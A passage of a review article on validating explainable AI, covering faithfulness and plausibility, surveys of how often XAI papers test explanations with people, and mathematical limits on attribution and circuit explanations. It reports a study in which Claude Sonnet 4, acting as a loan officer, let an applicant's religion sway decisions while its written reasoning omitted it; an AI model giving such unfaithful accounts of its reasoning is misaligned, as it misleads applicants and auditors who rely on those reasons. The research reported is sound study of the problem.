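# Validating explainable AI: what the evidence shows and which studies are missing

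## What explanation methods produce and what it means to validate them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to explain what machine learning models do. Many current models, especially deep neural networks, compute an output from an input using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model produced an output just by looking at those numbers. An explanation method takes such a model, and usually one of its outputs, and returns an account of why the model behaved as it did, which may be a list of scores, a heatmap or a sentence. Most methods are "post-hoc", meaning they work on a model that already exists. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to understand from the start, such as a short decision tree.

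Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that some systems, such as postal code sorting, don't need explanations because errors have minor consequences or people trust the system after long use. They argue that explanations are needed when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, a bank may want a fair lending model but cannot list every form of unfairness in advance. It can instead check explanations of the model's decisions for unfairness, but this is of little use if the explanations are false.

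Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers built explanation methods before agreeing on what the methods were for or what would count as success. They acknowledge that deep learning also advanced faster than its theory, but say that everyone could see its prediction scores improve, whereas explainability has no comparable measure of progress.

### What a refused applicant could be told

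*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses a lending example. A 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account applies for a loan. The bank's model computes a score from her age, income and balance, and the bank refuses her because the score falls below a threshold. The kind of explanation method the bank uses determines what it can tell her.

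Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, shares out the gap between this applicant's score and the model's average score:

f(x₀) = Φ₁(x₀) + … + Φ_d(x₀) + E(f(X))

Here f(x₀) is the applicant's score, each Φ is the share that SHAP assigns to one of the d features, and E(f(X)) is the average score. Suppose the average is 0.60 and her score is 0.35. SHAP might return +0.02 for age, −0.05 for income and −0.22 for balance, which add up to −0.25, the difference between her score and the average. For an image, a heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows the same kind of numbers as colours over the pixels.

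The balance's share of −0.22 does not guarantee that a larger balance would raise the score. The share for one feature generally depends on all the others, so a change in the balance can also move the shares for age and income. Günther and colleagues show that we can safely infer the effect of changing a feature from its share only if the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. In their medical example, the SHAP values for age rise with age across similar patients, yet the predicted risk for one of those patients falls when only that patient's age increases.

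A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would alter the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The applicant with $4,000 might be told to raise her balance to $14,000. This is more useful to her than "your credit score was too low", a contrast that *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) draws using a refused mortgage applicant. This advice assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when she reapplies.

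She will probably read more into the advice than it contains. Günther and colleagues list three things she is likely to assume:

- a balance above $14,000 would also be enough;
- the advice will survive other changes, such as being two years older by the time she has saved the money;
- people in a similar position would get similar advice.

All of these hold for some models, but any of them can fail with a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. The counterfactual is still formally correct when that happens, because the model does approve an applicant with exactly those details. The applicant cannot tell which kind of model the bank uses.

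An explanation also depends on the comparison used to produce it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) generated reasons for credit denials on real loan data, first by comparing each applicant with the average applicant and then with similar applicants. In the second comparison, loan size was no longer a reason, because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, and annual income became the main reason.

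Concept-based methods give coarser explanations. They search a model's intermediate layers for properties that people already have a word for. This adds little for a model with three named inputs, but if the bank's model read a whole application letter, a concept method might report that something like "unstable employment" counted against the applicant, even though no field on the form has that name.

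Some researchers try to explain a network's internal workings. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by disabling or overwriting parts of the network's activity and observing how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to name. For the refused applicant, these methods would produce a diagram of components or a list of features with labels such as "low savings", which an auditor might use but the applicant could not.

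In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates matched, but the difference between the two groups inside the model grew from layer to layer. When the researchers amplified that difference and fed it back in at sensitive layers, they reversed nearly all decisions in one direction. They could not use SAEs to trace this signal to particular features. Since the signal did not sway ordinary decisions, a list of SAE features could omit it and still accurately explain any one refusal, but an auditor relying on that list would miss the signal.

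The last option, if the lender uses a language model, is to have the model write out its reasons, either after the decision or as step-by-step reasoning before it (a "chain of thought"). *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model produces this text by the same process as any other output, without access to a record of how it reached the decision.

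Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, show that a model's written reasoning can omit a factor that affected its decision. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, act as a loan officer on two applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one case and acceptable in the other, and never cited religion. Across 2,500 applications the effect was small, and applicants from minority religions were 3.7 percentage points more likely to be approved. When the decision flipped, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

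### Faithfulness and plausibility

Claude's two paragraphs about debt were convincing but left out what had made the difference. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to write plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful to the model they describe.

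Whether an explanation looks right is therefore poor evidence of whether it is true. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes this point with heatmaps. The model and the explanation method may each be sound or flawed, which gives four cases. The table applies the review's argument to the loan, assuming that a low balance is a proper reason to refuse it and age is not.

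| What drove the refusal | What the method reports | How it looks | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (sound model) | Balance (sound method) | Sensible | Yes |
| Age (flawed model) | Age (sound method) | Odd | Yes |
| Balance (sound model) | Age (faulty method) | Odd | No |
| Age (flawed model) | Balance (faulty method) | Sensible | No |

Someone who sees "age" knows that something is wrong but cannot tell whether to repair the model or discard the explanation method. If they see "balance", the system may be healthy or may have two faults that mask each other. The assumption that a sensible explanation means all is well and an odd one means everything is broken holds only in the top row. The table is a simplification, since two faults will often produce an odd explanation too, which makes odd explanations even harder to interpret.

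Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An implausible one at least gives people a reason to check further. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation of how the model produced it.

An explanation can also be faithful when the decision it explains is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. If the model refused a creditworthy applicant because of her age, an explanation that cites her age is faithful, even though the refusal was wrong.

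### The missing answer key

Checking the loan model is routine. The bank sets aside past loans that the model has never seen, has the model predict which borrowers repaid, and uses its repayment records to count how often the model was right. To check an explanation the same way, the bank would need a record of correct explanations, which normally doesn't exist. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) cites this lack of "ground truth" as a main reason why evaluation is so difficult.

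People cannot write the missing answers themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. An experienced loan officer can mark which facts ought to count against an applicant, but comparing an explanation with those marks tests whether it matches the officer's view of lending, which is a test of plausibility. A method that accurately exposed a bad model would score poorly on it.

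The bank has every number in the model and can run it on any applicant, but the model's reasoning is still unknown in the sense that the bank has no short explanation it knows to be correct. Even a simple model may not have a single correct explanation, since the reasons for the credit denials described above changed with the choice of comparison.

In place of an answer key, researchers use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that these rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier traced the tests then in use to three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse:

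- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two nearly identical applicants with the same result should then get nearly identical explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A tester can then delete the features that an attribution ranks highest and expect the decision to change.

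Each is open to doubt. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the idea that models with similar outputs must produce them in the same way. One lending model could rely on income and another on balance, and if income and balance are usually correlated, the models would agree about almost everybody. The same correlation is a problem for the deletion test, because a model that relied on the balance may use income to reach the same decision once the balance is removed.

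Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than judged yes or no. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and it is always possible to find an input where it fails. A measure of degree could show that a method is faithful enough for one task, or for one group of similar inputs, and unreliable elsewhere.

### Properties and metrics

A property is a desired quality of an explanation, such as faithfulness. A metric is a procedure for measuring a property numerically. The deletion test becomes a metric once someone specifies how many features to delete, what to replace them with and how to score the change in the output.

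Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and matched them to seven properties: fidelity (their word for faithfulness), plausibility, parsimony (the explanation is short), coverage (every case gets an explanation), continuity (similar cases get similar explanations), consistency (a second run gives the same result) and efficiency. Of the 41 groups, 21 relate at least in part to fidelity, so a claim that a method "scores well on faithfulness" means little unless the reader knows which metric was used. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good result.

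An explanation method can also score well on some properties without reflecting how the model works. A bank that told every refused applicant "your balance is too low" would have explanations that were short, perfectly repeatable and available for every refusal, whatever its model was doing. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of a related circularity in counterfactual methods. Many of these methods search for a small, realistic change, so scoring well on smallness and realism shows mainly that the search worked. For these reasons, Dembinsky and colleagues treat fidelity as the foundation and the other properties as additions to it.

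### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. Their scheme is still in use, for instance in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026).

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with domain experts or other intended users doing their real task, or something close to it. In lending, loan officers could look for wrongly refused applications, or a lawyer could work on a discrimination case, with and without the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline. Such experiments are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system serves its intended purpose.

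Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations. In a forward simulation, they see an application with its explanation and predict the model's decision, even if that decision is wrong. In a counterfactual simulation, they also see the decision and work out what would have to change to reverse it.

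In functionally grounded evaluation, a computer scores the explanation on a proxy for quality, such as the number of features it mentions, and no people are involved. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something that matters. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. When they wrote, it was an open question which proxies suit which real tasks.

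Passing a test at a higher level does not show that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve. The system would therefore pass an application-grounded test even though all its explanations are false.

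Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the type of evaluation should match the claim. A bank that says its explanations help refused applicants qualify later can test this by following those applicants. If it says the explanations show what caused the refusals, it has to test the explanations against the model.

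## Surveys of how much validation is done

Several teams have counted how often XAI papers include tests of their explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites an early count by Tim Miller and colleagues, who found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 190 studies published between 1990 and 2017, of which only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Suh's and Nauta's teams then made larger counts of their own.

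### New methods at major conferences

Nauta and colleagues searched the proceedings of twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words such as "explainable" or "interpretability". They found 606 papers and removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work until 361 remained. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method. Among the 312:

- 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, which means that the authors showed a few examples that looked reasonable;
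- 58% included some quantitative evaluation;
- 22% included a user study.

Only 23% of the papers with a user study recruited domain experts, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312. The other user studies relied on lay people doing simplified tasks.

The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, so Nauta and colleagues concluded that the field was maturing. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. The figures for quantitative evaluation and user studies may be a little low, because the team read only the main text of each paper and would have missed experiments reported only in an appendix.

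Most of the 58% of papers with quantitative evaluation measured only one or two properties. Of these, 73 measured exactly one, often "coherence", the team's name for plausibility. A typical coherence test compares a heatmap with the part of the image that a person marked as important. Papers that used only this kind of test reported a quantitative result but did not test faithfulness.

Some authors skipped evaluation because they considered their model interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues were not persuaded, citing the objection that even a simple type of model becomes unreadable once it is large enough. Other authors gave mathematical arguments instead of experiments.

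### A search of the wider literature

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted to cover the whole field. With a research librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts that mentioned XAI or a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". After excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

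That was too many to read, so the team added a second filter. A paper passed if its title or abstract contained "human", "user" or a similar word closely followed by a term such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored the 253 papers that passed by hand and set aside 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 reported some kind of study with people. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

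The 109 papers without a study had abstracts that suggested human involvement. Some authors had trained a model on data from people or compared its explanations with human annotations, but had never shown an explanation to anyone. Others said their method was explainable by design. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues, who had called for more testing with people, but five of the eleven reported no such test.

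The weak point of the design is the second filter. The team counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human study without reading them. The search terms also leave out the word "study", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study" and none of the listed phrases would have failed the filter, although "user study" is a standard name for this kind of experiment.

Suh and colleagues accept that their search may be inaccurate, but argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true share would be only 7%.

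### Recent papers, classified by a language model

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at newer work from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. They describe the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, though their breakdown by conference also includes ICLR 2025. They selected abstracts by keyword and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, decide which papers were mainly about explaining models. This left 617. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers:

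- 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution;
- 56% claimed to test faithfulness;
- 17% proposed a new evaluation metric;
- 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability;
- 11% included a user study.

About 20% of the papers emphasised theory, nearly twice the share that included a formal definition. The researchers found that this theory usually dealt with side issues rather than with what an explanation is.

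Gemini's task was to record what authors claimed, not to judge whether the claims were sound. The 56% is therefore the share of papers whose authors say they tested faithfulness, by whatever test they chose.

To check Gemini's answers, the researchers picked 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered the questions by hand. They agreed with Gemini on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The sample also had roughly one check per question, which is too few to show how well Gemini answered any particular question.

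Gemini's errors matter most for things that are rare. If it wrongly detected a user study in 12% of the papers that had none, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if none contained one. It reported 11%, so its rate of false detections on this question must have been lower than 12%, but an error of a few percentage points would still change the result considerably. The faithfulness figure of 56% is more robust. If Gemini made errors at a rate of 12% in both directions, the true share would be about 58%.

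Between 9% and 11% of papers at each conference had user studies. This consistency makes a chance result less likely, but Gemini could have made the same mistake at every conference.

### Why the percentages differ

The three surveys put the share of XAI papers with a user study at 22%, 0.7% and 11%. Each team calculated its figure correctly, but the teams counted different things.

| Survey | Papers in the total | How the team found user studies | Papers with a user study | Share |
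|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Read the main text of every paper | About 69 | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | Filtered by keyword, then read 253 | 128 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 XAI papers at three recent conferences | Asked a language model | About 65 | 11% |

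The percentage depends heavily on which papers are counted in the total. The 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found are 0.7% of all the papers in their search but 54% of the 237 relevant papers that passed their filter. The larger total includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, even if it proposes no method. It would include, for example, a paper by engineers who used SHAP to see which sensors a forecasting model relied on. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientific uses of explanations may not need a study with people, but they think such cases are a small minority.

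The 0.7% is also too low as an estimate of how many XAI papers include human studies. The other two surveys cover different years, so they share no papers, and together they contain about 134 papers with user studies. That is more than Suh and colleagues found in a decade of literature, even though it comes from a limited set of conferences. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies. Dividing 607 by 18,254 gives about 3%. This figure is rough because the two teams had different inclusion rules, but it suggests that the keyword filter missed most of the studies. It also fits Suh and colleagues' argument that the true share is low even if their search was poor.

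Part of the fall from 22% to 11% comes from the choice of papers, so not all of it can be read as a decline in user studies since 2020. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while about a quarter of the papers in the newer survey did not. Even if all the newer user studies were in papers that introduced a method, only about 14% of those papers would include a user study.

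The choice of conferences probably explains more of the difference. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on computer vision, language, search and the web. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their analysis on small samples of papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, and ACL 2025, a language conference, they found user studies in 19% and 20%, close to the older figure. They also note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not survey.

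None of the surveys establishes what the share should be. Suh and colleagues call testing with people the gold standard and compare an untested explanation method to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison is fair when researchers claim that people will understand or benefit from an explanation. If they claim only that the explanation is faithful, a user study could mislead them. Nauta and colleagues cite the concern that people prefer simple explanations close to what they already expect, which puts methods that reflect the network more accurately at a disadvantage. So not all of the 78% of papers without a user study in the older survey were inadequately tested. The 33% with only anecdotal evidence are a clearer problem, because a few well-chosen examples support neither kind of claim.

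### What people who use the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people who use explanation methods how they check those methods. They received 43 responses and analysed 34, excluding nine people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Each person described a recent project and could choose several answers to most questions.

| How they evaluated correctness | Share of the 34 |
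|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Did not evaluate, but expected explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not evaluate, and were unsure whether explanations were correct | 8.8% |

In total, eight people (23.5%) did not evaluate the explanations, and five of them trusted the explanations because they looked right. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, has a similar weakness because it tests plausibility. Asked separately about difficulties, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation.

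These percentages come from very few people. The 44.1% is 15 out of 34. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (15/34), n is the number of people (34) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which runs from roughly 29% to 61%. The same formula gives about 12% to 40% for the people who did not evaluate and 22% to 52% for those who used a quantitative metric. The survey therefore shows that not knowing how to check an explanation is a common problem, but the sample is too small to show whether it affects a third of users or more than half.

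The formula also assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry, so the results provide little evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. Three quarters of the respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, even though many had no reliable way of knowing whether the explanations were correct.

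When asked why they had picked a method, 52.9% of respondents cited ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity and only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore the available metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to real work. That may be true, but the survey did not ask respondents why they had not used a metric. They may not have known about the metrics or may have had no convenient software for them.

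### How many metrics there are

A shortage of metrics does not explain the lack of validation. Dembinsky and colleagues set out to collect every automated metric that researchers had proposed. An ordinary search would not work because Google Scholar returned more than 200,000 results for "XAI", and authors often introduce metrics in papers about something else and share no common vocabulary for them.

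They therefore started with existing reviews. They searched three databases, most recently on 15 January 2025, and found 673 articles, only six of which proposed a metric. A manual search added 39 more papers that did. They then followed the references in the articles they had found, and the references in those, until few new metrics appeared, which produced 317 of the final 362 papers. In total, they reviewed 1,459 papers and read 866 in full to identify their 41 groups of metrics.

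This design measures how many metrics researchers have invented but not how often they are used, because the team excluded papers that only applied an existing metric. The team also excluded all evaluation by people. Following references backwards favours older work, since a new metric may not have been cited yet.

The papers are spread unevenly across the groups of metrics. One group, which compares explanations with a supposed correct answer, has 119 papers, while half of the groups have five or fewer, including eight with only one. Coverage also varies by type of explanation, and the team found only two groups used for explanations written in ordinary language.

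Having many metrics has not produced agreement. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, examined eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and found three main problems:

- Researchers use the same name for different metrics and different names for the same property.
- They rely heavily on automated scores, and seldom test explanations with people or in real use.
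- They often do not provide code, so some metrics exist only as definitions.

They also found that authors often introduce a metric without stating which property it measures and rarely discuss cases where two metrics disagree. They propose a standard reporting form as a remedy.

The eleven surveys include those by Nauta and colleagues and Dembinsky and colleagues, so this summarizes earlier findings and does not independently confirm them. The surveys also do not all agree. Gipiškis and Kurasova report that one 2021 survey found that measures of how well people perform a task with an AI system dominated the evaluation literature. The surveys' findings, like the counts of user studies, depend on which papers the reviewers chose to read.

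### Whether the studies were any good

A count of validation studies does not measure their quality. Suh and colleagues counted any paper that reported a study with people, and they were unimpressed by many of the 128 that met this criterion. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Some studies had two or three domain experts. Many used college students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts, and many did not disclose whether the participants had any connection to the authors.

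The questions were often poor as well. In some studies, participants only had to say whether they found something explainable, yes or no. In others, they chose between the explanation being tested and an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. A favourable answer to either question is weak evidence that anyone understood the model.

Suh and colleagues did not count how many studies had each of these faults. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to 2022 more systematically and found that 88.2% gave no reason for the number of participants. The usual justification is a power analysis, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. A study with too few people can easily miss a real difference between two explanation methods.

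Despite this, 68.2% of the papers drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general. Peters and Carman put a paper in this group if it contained even one such sentence, even if its other claims were narrower. They found no evidence that papers with broader claims had larger samples. Only 5% of the papers described their work as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused a small sample.

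Pičulin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their 607 papers. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations and poorly represented real users and settings. Most also lacked a baseline or a placebo. A placebo here is an explanation that looks genuine but carries no information about the model. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether participants benefited from the explanation's content or merely responded to being given an explanation.

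## Mathematical limits on explanations

Better study designs would fix many of the faults described above, but no study can remove the limits on explanations that follow from mathematics. Researchers usually prove such a limit by finding two models that get the same explanation but behave differently. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which model they have.

### When feature attributions do no better than guessing

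Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a person can infer about a model from its attribution scores. Their theorems cover every attribution method that has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline output, as the SHAP shares did for the refused loan applicant.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the scores for the parts.

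SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient (how fast the output changes with each feature) along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

The theorems are about yes-or-no questions on how the model behaves near one input. An applicant might ask whether paying off some debt would raise her score, and an auditor might ask whether the model is using a feature it should ignore. Suppose someone answers such a question from the attribution scores alone. Sensitivity is how reliably they say "yes" when the answer is yes, and specificity is how reliably they say "no" when it is no, both measured on the worst-case model. The main theorem is:

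specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The proof starts with two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, then changes their behaviour further away until both get the same scores. Any answer based on the scores alone is then wrong for one of the models.

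Bilodeau and colleagues use functions of the form axⁿ − x as a small example. Let x be the applicant's debt, scaled so that hers is 1, and let the baseline be no debt. Compare two models:

f(x) = 0.5x³ − x  and  g(x) = −0.5x

Both f and g equal 0 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 1, so Integrated Gradients attributes −0.5 to her debt in both cases. Under g, paying off a little debt raises her score. Under f, the slope at x = 1 is +0.5, so paying off a little debt lowers her score, and she would have to pay off more than 38% of the debt to raise it.

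The theorem does not cover every case. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so f could not occur. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and correctly answers questions about very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the debt and see how the output changes, without using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely first, because repeated runs of the model can then outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

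### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation of one decision reveals anything about the model's behaviour that the decision alone did not. Let F be the class of models that the recipient considers possible, f the actual model, x₀ the input and E(f, x₀) the explanation. They define two sets:

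F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

The first set contains the models that fit the decision, and the second contains those that also fit the explanation. If several explanations are valid, as with counterfactuals, F_explain contains every model for which the given one is valid. Now draw a random sample S of n inputs, and let F|S stand for all the patterns of outputs that models in F can produce on that sample. The explanation is **informative** with respect to F and n if

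Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

An explanation passes if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which it rules out a pattern of outputs that the decision had left possible. This condition is easy to meet, since learning about a tiny region around the applicant is enough. A method is informative for a class if its explanations pass for every model in the class and almost every input once n is large enough. It is fully uninformative if they fail for every model, almost every input and every n.

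Suppose an applicant knows that her score is a linear function of her balance. She scores 0.35 at $4,000, and her explanation gives the gradient as 0.02 per $1,000. Only one line fits, so she can work out that she would score 0.55 at $14,000. Now suppose she knows only that the score is a smooth curve that stays within 0.001 of some straight line. The gradient is then fully uninformative. To prove this, take any such curve through her score, and any finite sample of other applicants. Bend the curve in an interval around $4,000 too narrow to include any of their balances, until it has the right gradient. The sampled applicants' scores stay the same, so the explanation doesn't rule out any scores they could have had before she knew the gradient.

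The table gives the main results for tabular data. An anchor is a rule, such as "balance under $6,000 and age under 40", together with its precision, which is the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, and a weak one is any input with a different decision.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
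|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees with a maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
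| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can give every sampled applicant a separate tiny region that contains none of those inputs, so it can produce any outputs on the sample without changing her SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K regions, and a large sample can need more than that.

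SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their parts are trees of unlimited depth. For example, the SHAP value for a person's balance is then exactly what that balance contributes minus the average contribution, but the contribution may be quite different for a balance one dollar higher. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided they do not overlap).

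Ulrike von Luxburg, who leads the group, chose this work for an invited talk at NeurIPS (2026). According to the talk's title, informative explanations "only exist for simple functions". That claim is stronger than the theorems, as the last two rows of the table show. An applicant given a strong counterfactual knows that every smaller change would also end in refusal, however complex the model is. In practice, though, the search that software uses is not guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. Von Luxburg proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations, partly because of the EU AI Act. A lender could, for example, add a range of balances that it has checked.

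The definition's main weakness is that it ignores how likely each possible model is. A very jagged model counts as much as a smooth one, even if training almost never produces such jagged models. An explanation could therefore make one behaviour much more likely and still count as uninformative. Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on probability to future research. They also say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data.

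### Many mechanisms in one small network

Researchers who look for circuits can examine and change a network's internal activity, which gives them far more evidence than one decision and its explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this evidence leads to a single mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every circuit in it, and they tried the two usual search strategies.

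One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The team ran each circuit on its own and kept the 85 that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while staying consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test the match, researchers copy some neurons' activity from one run of the network into another and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. The team tried only two algorithms. Both got perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

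Most of these explanations were incompatible, meaning that they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because the evidence fits more than one answer. This result comes from an exhaustive search, not a general theorem like the results above, but one counterexample is enough to show that the tests do not guarantee a unique explanation.

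The problem grew with the size of the network. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

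A researcher who stops at the first circuit that passes may have picked one of thousands, which undermines any search for the one true explanation. Suppose a lender finds a circuit that uses applicants' postcodes and fully reproduces the model's refusals. If a second circuit also reproduces them, disabling the first will not stop the refusals.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal activity and that this activity can produce every possible output. Roughly, the activity then still contains all the information in the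 input, so a powerful enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. The team got perfect scores even from language models with random weights on a task that involves working out which person in a sentence receives something.

### Replies to these results

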